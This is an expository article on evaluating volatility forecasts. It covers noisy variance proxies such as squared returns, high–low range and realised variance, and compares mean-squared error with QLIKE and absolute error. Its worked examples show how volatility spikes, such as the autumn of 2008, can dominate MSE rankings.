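# Mean-squared error and its alternatives for scoring volatility forecasts

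## What does a volatility forecast predict, and what is it scored against?

A volatility forecast estimates how much the price of a financial asset will move over a coming period, most often the next trading day, but not in which direction. Benoît Mandelbrot observed in 1963 that large price changes tend to follow large ones, of either sign, and small changes tend to follow small ones. This pattern, called volatility clustering, makes the size of tomorrow's move partly predictable even when its direction is not.

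The daily return, r, is the change in the logarithm of the price over a day, which is close to the percentage change when the move is small. Its variance is the expected squared distance of the return from its mean. The mean daily return is tiny compared with the usual daily move, so most work sets it to zero, which makes the variance equal to the expected squared return. Volatility is the square root of variance and has the same units as the return. A share with a daily volatility of 1% has a variance of 1, in squared percentage points. If its volatility rises to 4%, its variance rises to 16, so turmoil looks far more extreme when measured by variance than by volatility.

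The usual target of a forecast is the conditional variance, the variance of the next return given everything known beforehand:

σ²ₜ = E[r²ₜ | information up to day t−1]

The condition matters because a share whose variance averages 1 over many years might have a conditional variance of 0.4 in a quiet summer week and 12 on the morning after a large bank fails. The variance forecast, h, is a model's prediction of σ². In the literature, "volatility forecast" often means a forecast of variance.

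Kilic (2025), in *Linear and nonlinear econometric models against machine learning models*, lists several uses of volatility forecasts, including asset pricing, portfolio allocation, risk measurement, margin setting and the surveillance of financial stability. Shi, Yu and Zhang (2025) give a similar list in *Realized Volatility Forecasting*. A risk manager wants to know how large a loss to prepare for. If returns are normally distributed and the forecast of daily volatility is 1%, a loss worse than about 2.3% should occur on one day in a hundred. If the forecast is 2%, the size of that loss doubles. An option trader needs the forecast because an option's pay-off cannot fall below zero, so wider price movements make the option worth more. A portfolio manager may use it to decide how much of a risky asset to hold. In Kilic's example, an investor who aims for an annual volatility of 20% puts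 half the money into the risky asset when its forecast volatility is 40%, and all of it when the forecast falls to 20%.

### Three stand-ins for a variance that nobody observes

Conditional variance cannot be measured the way temperature can, even after the day is over, because it describes the spread of returns that might have occurred, and only one of them did. For example, a return of 0.1% is compatible with a volatility of 2%.

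Forecasters therefore use a volatility proxy, often written σ̂², as an observable stand-in for the true variance σ². They want the proxy to be conditionally unbiased, meaning that its expected value given past information equals σ². Such a proxy can be far from σ² on any one day, but the direction of its error is not predictable. *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies* (Patton, 2004) compares the three proxies in common use.

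The simplest proxy for the day's variance, σ², is the squared daily return, r², which needs only closing prices. It is unbiased when the mean return is zero, because σ² is then by definition the expected value of r².

The second is the high–low range, the logarithm of the day's highest price minus the logarithm of its lowest. It reflects movement that the closing price misses, as when a share falls 3% by noon and recovers by the close. If the log price follows a Brownian motion (a random walk in continuous time with normally distributed steps), the squared range overstates the day's variance on average by a factor of 4 log 2, or about 2.77. Multiplying the range by 0.6006 before squaring removes that bias.

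Realised variance (RV), the third, is the sum of squared returns over short intervals within the day. With m intervals,

RV = r₁² + r₂² + … + rₘ²

and m = 1 gives back the squared daily return. The New York Stock Exchange trades for six and a half hours, so five-minute returns give m = 78.

To compare the proxies' precision, Patton assumes a day with a mean return of zero, no price jumps and constant volatility. He measures precision by each proxy's mean-squared error, the expected squared gap between the proxy and σ². Write the daily return as r = σε, where ε is a standard normal variable. The error of the squared return is then σ²(ε² − 1). Since ε⁴ has an expected value of 3, the expected square of that error is σ⁴(3 − 2 + 1) = 2σ⁴. Realised variance is the sum of m squared intraday returns. Each intraday return has variance σ²/m, so its square has a mean-squared error of 2σ⁴/m² by the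 same calculation. The m errors are independent, so their variances add up to 2σ⁴/m. The range needs a longer calculation, which gives about 0.4073σ⁴.

For σ² = 1 the figures are as follows, the last column being the square root of the one before it.

| Proxy | Mean-squared error | Value when σ² = 1 | Typical size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared daily return | 2σ⁴ | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| Squared adjusted range | 0.4073σ⁴ | 0.41 | 0.64 |
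| RV, 13 half-hour returns | 2σ⁴/13 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| RV, 78 five-minute returns | 2σ⁴/78 | 0.026 | 0.16 |

The squared return's typical error is larger than the variance it is meant to measure. If returns are normal and the true variance is 1, the squared return is below 0.45 on half of all days, below 0.1 on about a quarter of them, and above 3.8 on one day in twenty. Five-minute realised variance would lie between roughly 0.7 and 1.35 on nineteen days in twenty. The range uses only two prices a day but is as precise as realised variance from about five intraday returns.

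In real markets, daily returns have fatter tails than the normal distribution, which increases the error of the squared return most directly. If returns follow a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom, the expected fourth power of ε is 6 instead of 3, and the mean-squared error of the squared return rises from 2σ⁴ to 5σ⁴. For the range, the factor 0.6006 is correct only under the assumed price process.

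Cutting the day into shorter intervals shrinks the sampling variance of realised variance, 2σ⁴/m, towards zero, but it also makes noise in recorded prices matter more. These prices bounce between what buyers bid and what sellers ask, and over very short intervals this bounce swamps the movement of the underlying price and inflates the sum. Five-minute intervals are the customary compromise, and Kilic uses them. Patton adds that reliable high-frequency prices exist only for the most heavily traded assets, not for most assets.

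Because volatility also changes during the day, realised variance estimates integrated variance, the total variance accumulated along the day's actual price path. Nobody knows that total the evening before, so the forecast target is its expected value. On Patton's simple day, integrated variance equals its expected value. His results also hold for expected integrated variance as long as the realised measure is unbiased.

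A noisy proxy can make a good forecast look bad. Suppose a model forecasts a variance of h = 1 every day and the true variance is always 1. This perfect forecast has a mean-squared error of 2 when scored against squared returns, but 0.026 when scored against five-minute realised variance. Models in the ARCH family, which let variance depend on past returns, fitted historical data well but seemed to forecast poorly when researchers judged them by squared or absolute returns. *Answering the Critics* (Andersen and Bollerslev, 1997) showed that the same models forecast the latent volatility very accurately.

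### Where the forecasts come from

Proxies from past days are also the raw material of most forecasts. A rolling window simply averages recent squared returns with equal weights. Patton uses 60 days:

hₜ = (r²ₜ₋₁ + r²ₜ₋₂ + … + r²ₜ₋₆₀) / 60

RiskMetrics is a set of techniques and data for measuring the market risk of portfolios, set out in MSCI's *1996 RiskMetrics Technical Document* (1996). Its volatility forecast is an exponentially weighted moving average, in which the weight on each past day shrinks by a constant proportion as the day recedes. The version for daily data that Patton tests is

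hₜ = 0.94 hₜ₋₁ + 0.06 r²ₜ₋₁

The rolling window and RiskMetrics react very differently to a spike, a day or short run of days on which variance is many times its usual level. Suppose both forecasts are 1 and the price then moves 5% in a day, a squared return of 25. If the day that drops out of the window had a squared return of 1, the rolling-window forecast rises to 1.4. It stays near 1.4 for 60 trading days, then falls abruptly when the spike leaves the window. RiskMetrics jumps to 2.44. If later squared returns average 1, its excess over 1 shrinks by 6% a day, so RiskMetrics falls below the rolling-window forecast after about 21 trading days.

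GARCH models, which Tim Bollerslev introduced in 1986 as a generalisation of Robert Engle's ARCH model of 1982, add a constant and let the data choose the weights. In the most common version,

hₜ = ω + α r²ₜ₋₁ + β hₜ₋₁

and when α + β is below 1, forecasts for more distant days settle towards the long-run level ω/(1 − α − β). The RiskMetrics formula is the special case ω = 0, α = 0.06 and β = 0.94, which has no such level to return to.

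The heterogeneous autoregressive model, or HAR, starts from realised measures instead of daily returns. Corsi (2009), in *A Simple Approximate Long-Memory Model of Realized Volatility*, reasoned that a market contains traders who act daily, weekly and monthly, and that each group responds to volatility over its own horizon. The resulting model is a regression on three averages:

forecast for tomorrow = c + b₁ × (today's RV) + b₂ × (average RV over 5 days) + b₃ × (average RV over 22 days)

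Kilic describes it as the conventional benchmark in much of the literature on realised volatility. Corsi uses "RV" for the square root of realised variance, though he notes that the model works equally well for variance or its logarithm. Kilic also forecasts the square root and computes the statistical losses on it. Scale matters because taking a square root does not preserve unbiasedness. The squared return is an unbiased proxy for σ², but under normality its square root, the absolute return, averages about 0.8σ.

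### Loss functions and the two meanings of "robust"

A loss function L(σ̂², h) assigns a penalty to a forecast h given an outcome σ̂². Squared error is (σ̂² − h)² and absolute error is |σ̂² − h|, while QLIKE, a loss derived from the Gaussian likelihood, depends on the ratio of σ̂² to h. A forecast's expected loss is the probability-weighted average of its loss over all possible outcomes, which researchers estimate by averaging the loss over many days. The optimal forecast h* for a given loss and proxy is the number with the smallest expected loss, given what is known in advance.

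The optimal forecast depends on the loss function. Suppose, for example, that the true variance is 1 every day, and that the proxy is 0.5 with probability 0.9 and 5.5 with probability 0.1. The proxy is unbiased because its expected value is 0.45 + 0.55 = 1. One forecaster always predicts 1, which is correct, and another always predicts 0.5.

| Expected loss | h = 1 | h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, against the true variance | 0 | 0.25 |
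| Squared error, against the proxy | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| Absolute error, against the true variance | 0 | 0.50 |
| Absolute error, against the proxy | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Squared error is smallest at the proxy's mean, which is the true variance, and it ranks the correct forecast first in both cases. Absolute error is smallest at the proxy's median, which is 0.5 here, so a forecast of half the true variance scores better against the proxy than the correct forecast does. More data would not change this, because the figures are already exact expectations.

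Most work on forecasting takes the user's loss as given and derives the best forecast from it. Patton instead fixes the conditional variance as the target and asks which losses have it as their optimal forecast. He does not call the other losses invalid. A user whose loss really is proportional to |σ̂² − h| should want the conditional median of σ̂², which is a different target from the conditional variance.

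Patton calls a loss function "robust" if it ranks any two forecasts by expected loss in the same order whether they are scored against the true variance or a conditionally unbiased proxy. "Proxy-robust" is a clearer name, because statisticians have long used "robust" for methods that a few extreme observations cannot dominate, a property better called "outlier-resistant". Patton warns in a footnote that a proxy-robust loss will generally not be outlier-resistant.

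Squared error is proxy-robust, as it ranks the two forecasters correctly even with the noisy proxy, but it is not outlier-resistant. The one day in ten when the proxy reads 5.5 accounts for 90% of the correct forecast's expected loss. Absolute error is only partly outlier-resistant because it has no cap, and the same rare days account for half of the correct forecast's expected loss. A loss that capped each day's penalty at a fixed maximum would be outlier-resistant.

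## Why is mean-squared error the usual score?

Economists used mean-squared error to judge forecasts long before volatility models existed. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, preferred it for its "mathematical and statistical tractability", the same reason statisticians measure spread by the variance. They noted that squaring gives large errors more than proportionate weight, but did not think this particularly inappropriate in economic forecasting. Volatility researchers adopted the same score. Andersen and Bollerslev (1998), in *Answering the Skeptics*, the published version of their 1997 paper, observed that most evaluations of volatility forecasts relied on some mean-squared-error criterion. They added in a footnote that the score is a natural choice for forecasts of a mean, but less obviously so when the variance itself keeps changing.

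Four properties recommend the score. Only the first bears directly on whether it rewards the right forecast.

### Its expected value is lowest at the mean

Let m be the expected value of the proxy σ̂², given what the forecaster knows in advance. The forecast error σ̂² − h is the sum of (σ̂² − m) and (m − h). Squaring that sum and taking expectations gives

E[(σ̂² − h)²] = E[(σ̂² − m)²] + 2(m − h) E[σ̂² − m] + (m − h)²

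The middle term is zero because σ̂² equals m on average. The first term is the variance of the proxy, which no choice of h can change. Only (m − h)² depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when h = m. If the proxy is conditionally unbiased, m is the true variance σ², so

E[(σ̂² − h)²] = Var(σ̂²) + (σ² − h)²

The noise in the proxy adds the same amount to every forecast's expected loss, so it cancels when we compare two forecasts. In the earlier two-forecaster example, the correct forecast's expected loss was 2.25, all of it from the proxy's variance. The forecast of 0.5 had the same 2.25 plus its own squared error of 0.25.

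This argument is strong but has two limits. First, the expected squared error is finite only if the proxy has a finite variance. For squared returns, that requires a finite fourth moment, which a Student's t distribution with four or fewer degrees of freedom lacks. Second, the expected value of QLIKE is also lowest when the forecast equals the mean of the proxy, so the derivation rules out absolute error but gives no reason to prefer MSE to QLIKE.

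### It matches least squares

Researchers usually fit HAR models by ordinary least squares, which picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors over past days. Scoring the forecasts by MSE applies the same criterion to new days. Zhao and Qiao (2026), in *Forecasting Global Equity Volatility*, use squared errors at more stages than most researchers do. They fit a HAR model by least squares, correct it with a neural network trained on an objective built on squared errors, and then use MSE as their primary score.

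The match between fitting and scoring is much weaker for other models. Andersen and Bollerslev, like most users of GARCH, estimated their model by maximising a Gaussian likelihood, which is where QLIKE comes from. Comparing HAR with GARCH by MSE therefore judges HAR by the criterion used to fit it and GARCH by a different one. Even HAR is not always fitted by least squares. *Structured SDEs for Realized GARCH* (Yao, Chi and Gao, 2026) uses a HAR benchmark fitted by quasi-maximum likelihood. Scoring models by the criterion used to fit them is convenient, but it would require a different score for each family of models. Whether a model should be fitted with the loss it is judged by is a separate question.

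### It splits into noise, bias and variance

A forecast is itself partly a matter of luck, since a model fitted to a different stretch of history would have produced a different number. Write h̄ for the average forecast over such histories. If the forecast is independent of the noise in the proxy on the day it predicts, the expected squared error has three parts:

expected loss = Var(σ̂²) + (σ² − h̄)² + E[(h − h̄)²]

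These are the noise in the proxy, the squared bias of the forecast, and the variance of the forecast around its own average. (The last is a property of the forecasting method, and has nothing to do with the variance of the return.)

The 60-day rolling window and RiskMetrics show why the split is useful. Suppose returns are normal and the true variance has been 1 for a long time. Both methods are then unbiased, but RiskMetrics puts more weight on the last few days, so its forecast is more erratic. If the true variance then doubles to 2 and stays there, two thirds of the data in the rolling window still come from the calm period twenty trading days later. Its average forecast is only 1.33 by then, compared with 1.71 for RiskMetrics.

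| | Squared bias | Variance of forecast | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady variance of 1: rolling window | 0 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Steady variance of 1: RiskMetrics | 0 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| 20 days after doubling: rolling window | 0.444 | 0.067 | 0.511 |
| 20 days after doubling: RiskMetrics | 0.084 | 0.232 | 0.316 |

The rolling window scores better while nothing changes, RiskMetrics scores better after the change, and the split shows why in each case. The split also shows that an unbiased forecast can score worse than a biased one, a point Mincer and Zarnowitz made about business forecasts.

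Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, looked for every loss whose expected value is the sum of a bias, a noise term that does not depend on the predictions, and a variance term that does not depend on the outcomes. Bregman divergences, a family of losses each derived from a convex function, split this way, as do versions of them under an invertible change of variables. No other continuous loss that is zero only when the forecast is exactly right does. Absolute error therefore has no such split. QLIKE has one because it is the Bregman divergence derived from the function −log, although its bias is measured from the harmonic mean of the forecasts instead of the ordinary mean. Heskes also found that squared error is, up to a change of variables, the only symmetric loss with this split. Symmetry simplifies the arithmetic, but a risk manager may not want it, since forecasting variance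 too low does a different kind of damage from forecasting it too high.

### Mincer–Zarnowitz regressions and R²

Mincer and Zarnowitz also tied squared error to a regression that now bears their names. They regressed outcomes on forecasts. For volatility, the proxy takes the place of the outcome:

σ̂²ₜ = α + β hₜ + eₜ

A forecast equal to the true variance implies α = 0 and β = 1. A slope below 1 means that the forecasts swing too widely, so high ones tend to be too high and low ones too low. The same regression divides the mean-squared error into a part due to the wrong average level, a part due to the wrong slope, and a residual. A linear correction can reduce only the first two. In one set of forecasts of American gross national product for 1953–63, Mincer and Zarnowitz attributed 39% of the mean-squared error to the average level, which was too low, 5% to the slope and 55% to the residual.

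Patton and Sheppard (2007) explain in *Evaluating Volatility and Correlation Forecasts* that noise in the proxy makes the estimates of α and β less precise but doesn't invalidate the test. With squared returns, however, the inference depends on fourth powers of returns, so a few large moves strongly influence it. Taking roots or logs of both sides would reduce that influence, but the regression would then reject even a perfect forecast. Patton and Sheppard instead divide every term by hₜ, which gives less weight to days when the forecast is high and the proxy is noisier. In their simulations, this version was much better at detecting faulty forecasts in samples of realistic size.

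Many studies reported only the regression's R², the share of the proxy's variation that the fitted line explains. R² is a poorer guide than the MSE because it is computed after the regression has corrected the forecast's level and slope. A forecast that is always exactly twice the true variance therefore gets the same R² as the true variance would. Mincer and Zarnowitz had already warned that R² was not a generally useful measure of accuracy. In volatility research, it also caused a more specific misunderstanding.

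### The charge that volatility models forecast badly

By the mid-1990s, many studies had regressed squared returns on volatility forecasts and found that the forecasts explained little of the variation. The R² values that Andersen and Bollerslev collected for shares, bonds and currencies ranged from 0.001 to 0.106. Some researchers concluded that the models were seriously wrong, or at least of little practical use.

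Andersen and Bollerslev reproduced the problem first. They fitted a GARCH model to five years of daily returns on the Deutschmark and the yen against the dollar, up to September 1992, and forecast volatility for each of the next 260 weekdays. With squared daily returns as the proxy for true volatility, R² was 0.047 for the mark and 0.026 for the yen.

They then asked what a perfect model would have scored. Write the return as r = σz, where z has a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and an expected fourth power κ (its kurtosis). A forecaster who knew σ² every day would have an R² of

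R² = Var(σ²) / Var(r²), with Var(r²) = κ E[σ⁴] − (E[σ²])²

Since κ is at least 1, Var(r²) is at least κ times Var(σ²), and R² cannot exceed 1/κ. For normal returns κ = 3, so the limit is one third, and fatter tails lower it. For a correct GARCH model, R² is exactly α²/(1 − β² − 2αβ), where α and β are now the GARCH coefficients on the squared return and on past variance. The estimated coefficients gave 0.064 for the mark and 0.096 for the yen, so the mark forecasts' R² of 0.047 was not far below the most they could have achieved.

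Andersen and Bollerslev scored the same forecasts against realised variance, a better measure of the day's variance than the squared daily return. They computed it from five-minute returns, of which there are 288 a day because currencies trade around the clock. They also simulated a million days from a continuous-time version of each GARCH model, in which the true variance is known.

| Returns behind the proxy | Mark: data | Mark: simulation | Yen: data | Yen: simulation |
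|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 0.047 | 0.063 | 0.026 | 0.089 |
| Eight-hour | 0.133 | 0.151 | 0.095 | 0.198 |
| Hourly | 0.331 | 0.383 | 0.237 | 0.419 |
| Five-minute | 0.479 | 0.483 | 0.392 | 0.488 |
| True variance | – | 0.495 | – | 0.495 |

R² rose about tenfold for the mark and fifteenfold for the yen without any change to the forecasts. The simulation shows the same effect on mean-squared error, which was 0.084 for the mark and 0.097 for the yen against the variance that actually accumulated over each day, but 1.221 and 0.944 against squared daily returns. About nine tenths of the error measured against squared returns was therefore noise in the proxy.

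The answer is convincing for the mark, where the R² in the data nearly matches the simulated R² at five minutes. For the yen, the R² in the data is lower than in the simulation at every frequency, and Andersen and Bollerslev attribute part of the gap to a few sharp appreciations. Leaving out the two of the 260 days with the largest measured volatility raised the five-minute R² from 0.392 to 0.456. Squared errors were therefore still sensitive to a couple of extreme days, even after a better proxy had removed most of the noise.

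### One name for three scores

The discussion so far has assumed squared errors on the variance scale. In practice, "MSE" can mean any of three scores, which give the same miss very different weights. In the table below, the proxy is four times the forecast on both days.

| Scale | Squared error | Calm day: h = 0.5, σ̂² = 2 | Turbulent day: h = 4, σ̂² = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | (σ̂² − h)² | 2.25 | 144 |
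| Volatility | (σ̂ − √h)² | 0.50 | 4 |
| Log variance | (log σ̂² − log h)² | 1.92 | 1.92 |

The turbulent day counts 64 times as much as the calm one on the variance scale, 8 times as much on the volatility scale, and equally on the log scale. The derivation showing that the true variance is the best forecast holds only on the variance scale, because the mean of a square root or logarithm is not the square root or logarithm of the mean.

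Recent papers use all three scales. Yao and colleagues forecast the variance of 17 equity indices and report MSE on the variance scale, as does *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025). Kilic's 2025 comparison uses the volatility scale, as do Zhao and Qiao, who measure volatility by the daily high–low range of eight indices. Their one-day MSE of 0.159, against 0.161 for HAR, is in squared percentage points of volatility. In *On options-driven realized volatility forecasting*, Fan, Wang and Ye (2026) take logarithms before fitting HAR models to the S&P 500, so their root-mean-squared errors of 0.276 to 0.290 are in log units. Figures on different scales cannot be compared, and a reader who sees only the column heading "MSE" could easily miss the difference.

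MSE is also no longer always the main score. *A mixture autoregressive model based on Student's t-distribution* (2018) called squared error and QLIKE the two most widely used losses for volatility forecasts, and made QLIKE its primary one. Yao and colleagues also put QLIKE first, with MSE as an additional measure, while Zhao and Qiao put MSE first. The choice can affect which model looks better. In Yao and colleagues' results, the HAR benchmark has a lower QLIKE than GARCH on 16 of the 17 indices, but a lower MSE on only 6.

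## How do volatility spikes distort a mean-squared error comparison?

Realised variance is small on most days and very large on a few. *Generative Predictive Distributions for Time Series* (Llorens-Terrazas and Meitz, 2026) tabulates five-minute realised variance for the S&P 500 from April 1997 to August 2013. The median daily variance was 0.629 squared percentage points, a volatility of about 0.8%. The highest, in the autumn of 2008, was 60.563, a volatility of 7.8%. That day was about ten times as volatile as the median day, but its variance was 96 times as large.

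The series has a skewness of 10, against zero for a symmetric distribution, and a kurtosis of 167, against 3 for a normal distribution. Other assets are similar or more extreme. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* reports a kurtosis of 71 or 258 for the shares in the S&P 500, depending on whether it is measured across firms or over time for one firm. For five-day variance pooled over 21 shares and funds, *Estimation History and Retransformation in Machine-Learning Range-Variance Forecasting* (2026) reports a kurtosis 711 above the normal value, though some of that presumably comes from pooling calm assets with volatile ones.

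Most of this disappears on a logarithmic scale. In *A Practical Guide to Harnessing the HAR Volatility Model*, Clements and Preve (2019) find that the skewness of the same S&P 500 series drops from above 10 to 0.5 after taking logs. In *GNAR-HARX Models for Realised Volatility* (2025), the log realised variance of ten stock indices has a kurtosis between 3.3 and 4.6, not far from the normal distribution's 3. Spikes are therefore usually part of the normal variation in volatility, rather than recording errors or the result of a different process. If log variance is roughly normally distributed, variance will occasionally be many times its usual level, and a sample of several years should contain such days.

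Forecasting models do not remove the problem either, because the forecast errors that mean-squared error squares are also skewed. *Convolution Skew-t Distributions* (2026) fits HAR models to the realised volatility of the S&P 500 and nine other American series. The errors remain strongly right-skewed and heavy-tailed, even after capping the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end, and even though volatility has a much thinner tail than variance.

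### Squaring a squared return

With the squared daily return as the proxy, the squared error is

(r² − h)² = r⁴ − 2hr² + h²

so the score contains the fourth power of the return. A return three times as large as another contributes 81 times as much to that first term. Realised variance does not escape this, because squaring a sum of squared intraday returns again gives terms of the fourth degree, although the sum is a far less noisy quantity than a single squared return.

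*Neural Score-Driven Volatility and Risk Forecasting* (2026) reports enough to calculate how much this matters for the S&P 500. Over 5,632 days from January 2004 to May 2026, the daily return had a standard deviation of 1.185% and a kurtosis of about 16.5. Those two numbers and the sample size determine the sum of the fourth powers of the daily returns, which we can use to calculate any one day's share. The table covers the sample's largest fall, its largest rise, and the rebound of April 2025, when the American government paused most of its new tariffs.

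| Day | Log return | Share of all squared returns | Share of all fourth powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 March 2020 | −12.8% | 2.1% | 15% |
| 13 October 2008 | +11.0% | 1.5% | 8% |
| 9 April 2025 | +9.1% | 1.0% | 4% |

Three days in 22 years make up under 5% of the squared returns and about a quarter of the fourth powers.

The most recent turmoil looks mild by this measure. On 20 November 2026, a sell-off in artificial-intelligence shares took the S&P 500 down 3.7% and completed the index's worst week since April 2025 (Troise and Veiga, 2026, *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*). Earlier that month, the VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for the next 30 days, had jumped from 16.61 to 28.18 in one day, nearly tripling the implied variance (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Wall Street's Fear Gauge Went From 16.61 to 28.18*). Yet it would take the fourth powers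 of about 130 falls of 3.7% to add up to that of the fall on 16 March 2020.

A similar calculation works for realised variance. Llorens-Terrazas and Meitz evaluate forecasts on the last 2,096 days of their sample, which include the record day of 2008. A forecast of half the realised variance on that day would have a squared error of 917, which adds 0.44 to the average over the whole period. If every other day were a median day, and the forecast were again half the outcome, those days together would add only 0.10. The record day would then account for four fifths of the score, even though the forecast was wrong by the same proportion every day.

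### A hundred days with one spike

A single volatility spike can decide a ranking. Suppose the true variance is 1 on 99 days and 25 on one day, and the proxy measures it without noise. Forecaster A correctly predicts 1 on every calm day and predicts 9 on the day of the spike. Forecaster B predicts 1.5 on every calm day and 12 on the day of the spike.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on each calm day | 0 | 0.25 |
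| Total over 99 calm days | 0 | 24.75 |
| Squared error on the spike | 256 | 169 |
| MSE over 100 days | 2.56 | 1.94 |

B wins, despite being 50% too high on 99 days out of 100. Both forecasters saw something coming and both were far too low on the spike, B by slightly less. (QLIKE puts A first on the same hundred days.)

The example doesn't exaggerate the spikes in real data, at least by the usual measures of shape. A series with one value of 25 and 99 values of 1 has a skewness of 9.8 and a kurtosis of 98. The S&P 500 series has nearly the same skewness and a higher kurtosis.

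The loss difference makes the mechanism clearer than the two averages do. For two forecasts h₁ and h₂ scored against the same proxy σ̂²,

(σ̂² − h₁)² − (σ̂² − h₂)² = h₁² − h₂² − 2σ̂²(h₁ − h₂)
= (h₁ − h₂)(h₁ + h₂ − 2σ̂²)

Subtracting one forecast's squared error from another's cancels the square of the volatility proxy, which appears in both. The difference is linear in the proxy, so it is less sensitive to extreme outcomes than either forecast's MSE. On a given day, the higher forecast has the smaller squared error if the proxy is above the midpoint of the two forecasts.

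A still loses despite the cancellation. Taking A as the first forecast, each calm day gives (1 − 1.5)(2.5 − 2) = −0.25, which favours A. The spike gives (9 − 12)(21 − 50) = 87, which favours B. The 99 calm days add up to −24.75, so the single spike outweighs them. A would need 348 calm days, well over a year of trading, to tie with B. Even with a calm forecast of 1.93, almost double the true value, B would still have the lower total error over the 99 calm days and the spike.

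Why does a term that is only linear in the proxy remain so large? The forecasts themselves are higher on the spike, and so is the gap between them. Write each forecast as a multiple of the true variance, h₁ = aσ² and h₂ = bσ². With a perfect proxy, the loss difference becomes

σ⁴(a − b)(a + b − 2)

and the square of the variance is back. On a calm day a = 1 and b = 1.5, and the part after σ⁴ is −0.25. On the spike a = 0.36 and b = 0.48, and that part is only 0.139. In proportional terms, B's advantage on the spike is therefore little more than half of A's advantage on any one calm day. It decides the ranking because σ⁴ is 625 on the spike and 1 on the other days.

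Real forecasts behave this way because they depend on recent squared returns. Two GARCH models that differ only in the coefficient α, say 0.06 against 0.10, give forecasts that differ by 0.04 when yesterday's squared return was 1. After the fall of 16 March 2020, they would differ by 6.5. The few days after a large move can account for much of the difference in MSE between the two models, since their forecasts are then furthest apart and the outcomes are still high.

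### Noise that grows with the square of the variance

The example had a perfect proxy. With a noisy one, spikes do a second kind of damage, which Brownlees, Engle and Kelly, in *A practical guide to volatility forecasting through calm and storm* (2011), identified by comparing MSE with QLIKE. Write the proxy as the true variance times a random factor,

σ̂² = σ²z, where z has a mean of 1 and a variance of τ²

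On Patton's simple day, τ² is 2 for the squared daily return and 2/78 for five-minute realised variance, whatever the level of σ². The earlier split of expected squared error into forecast error and proxy noise becomes

E[(σ²z − h)²] = (σ² − h)² + τ²σ⁴

The noise term is proportional to the square of the true variance, so it grows by a factor of 625 when the variance rises from 1 to 25.

For QLIKE, the ratio of proxy to forecast is σ²z/h, and its logarithm splits into log(σ²/h) and log z. Since z averages 1,

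E[QLIKE] = [σ²/h − log(σ²/h) − 1] − E[log z]

The bracket is the loss that a perfect proxy would give. The remaining term does not contain σ². If the noise is small, log z is close to (z − 1) − (z − 1)²/2. The first part averages zero and the second averages −τ²/2, so noise raises expected QLIKE by about τ²/2 whether volatility is low or high.

| Added by noise | Squared daily return | Five-minute RV |
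|---|---|---|
| To expected MSE, σ² = 1 | 2 | 0.026 |
| To expected MSE, σ² = 25 | 1,250 | 16 |
| To expected QLIKE, either level | 1.27 | 0.013 |

(For the squared return, the noise is too large for the approximation, which would give 1. The exact figure for normal returns is 1.27.)

Scored against squared returns, a forecaster who knew the true variance would have an expected MSE of 2 in calm markets and 1,250 on the spike. Anyone tracking that score over time would wrongly conclude that the forecaster had lost all skill during the spike.

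This noise cancels between two forecasts in expectation, but not completely in a sample. The loss difference contains the term −2σ̂²(h₁ − h₂), so any error in the proxy σ̂² is multiplied by twice the gap between the forecasts. Suppose we score A and B against squared daily returns instead of the true variance. On the spike day, the return has a standard deviation of 5%, and A's loss minus B's is 150ε² − 63, where ε is the return divided by 5%. If the calm days contribute their expected total of −24.75, B has the lower total loss when ε² is above 0.585, which means the price moves by more than 3.8% in either direction on the spike day.

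For normal returns, the chance of that is about 44%. A would therefore win in more than half of such samples even though B has the lower expected MSE, and the ranking over a hundred days of forecasts would depend on whether one return was above or below 3.8%. With five-minute realised variance as the proxy, B would rank first more than 99% of the time. A better proxy thus fixes most of this second problem, but it does not change the spike's weight of 87 against 24.75.

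### The autumn of 2008

Brownlees and colleagues had a good opportunity to see both effects in market data, because their sample ended in one of the largest volatility surges on record. They forecast the variance of the S&P 500 from 2001 to 2008 with several GARCH-family models, and looked separately at September to December 2008. The table gives the losses by both scores from their *Online Appendix*, for one-day forecasts scored against realised variance. TARCH is a GARCH model in which falls in price raise variance more than rises do, EGARCH models the logarithm of variance, and the last row is the 60-day rolling window.

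| Model | MSE, 2001–2008 | MSE, autumn 2008 | QLIKE, 2001–2008 | QLIKE, autumn 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH | 4.357 | 102.628 | 0.273 | 0.344 |
| TARCH | 3.647 | 88.820 | 0.243 | 0.304 |
| EGARCH | 2.653 | 60.960 | 0.234 | 0.255 |
| 60-day average | 4.632 | 103.100 | 0.314 | 0.485 |

For TARCH, the MSE during the crisis was 24 times its average over the eight years, while QLIKE was only a quarter above its own average. Judging by QLIKE, the authors concluded that one-day forecasts had approximated volatility well even during the crisis, whereas the MSE alone would suggest that their accuracy had collapsed.

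Four months are about 4% of eight years, and the eight-year average includes the crisis, so the ratio could not be much above 24 even if every other day had contributed nothing. Multiplying each model's ratio by 4% suggests that those four months supplied between 93% and all of its MSE for the entire period. (For two models the product is just over 100%, so the crisis must have had slightly fewer trading days than the calendar implies.) An MSE ranking for 2001–2008 is therefore in practice a ranking for the autumn of 2008. The same four months supplied about 5% of TARCH's QLIKE.

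Because the ratio was already near its ceiling, it also revealed almost nothing about which forecasts had failed. TARCH's one-month forecasts deteriorated badly in the crisis, and their QLIKE more than tripled, from 0.415 to 1.380. Their MSE rose by a factor of 24, as did that of the one-day forecasts that had held up.

These data also allow a rough check of the noise calculation. The loss against squared returns minus the loss against realised variance estimates how much the extra noise in squared returns adds. For one-day GARCH forecasts, that gap grew from 23 over the full period to 601 in the crisis under MSE, and from 1.19 to 1.32 under QLIKE. The 60-day average fits the theory less well, since its QLIKE gap rose from 1.20 to 1.78, which is perhaps unsurprising with only about eighty days in the crisis.

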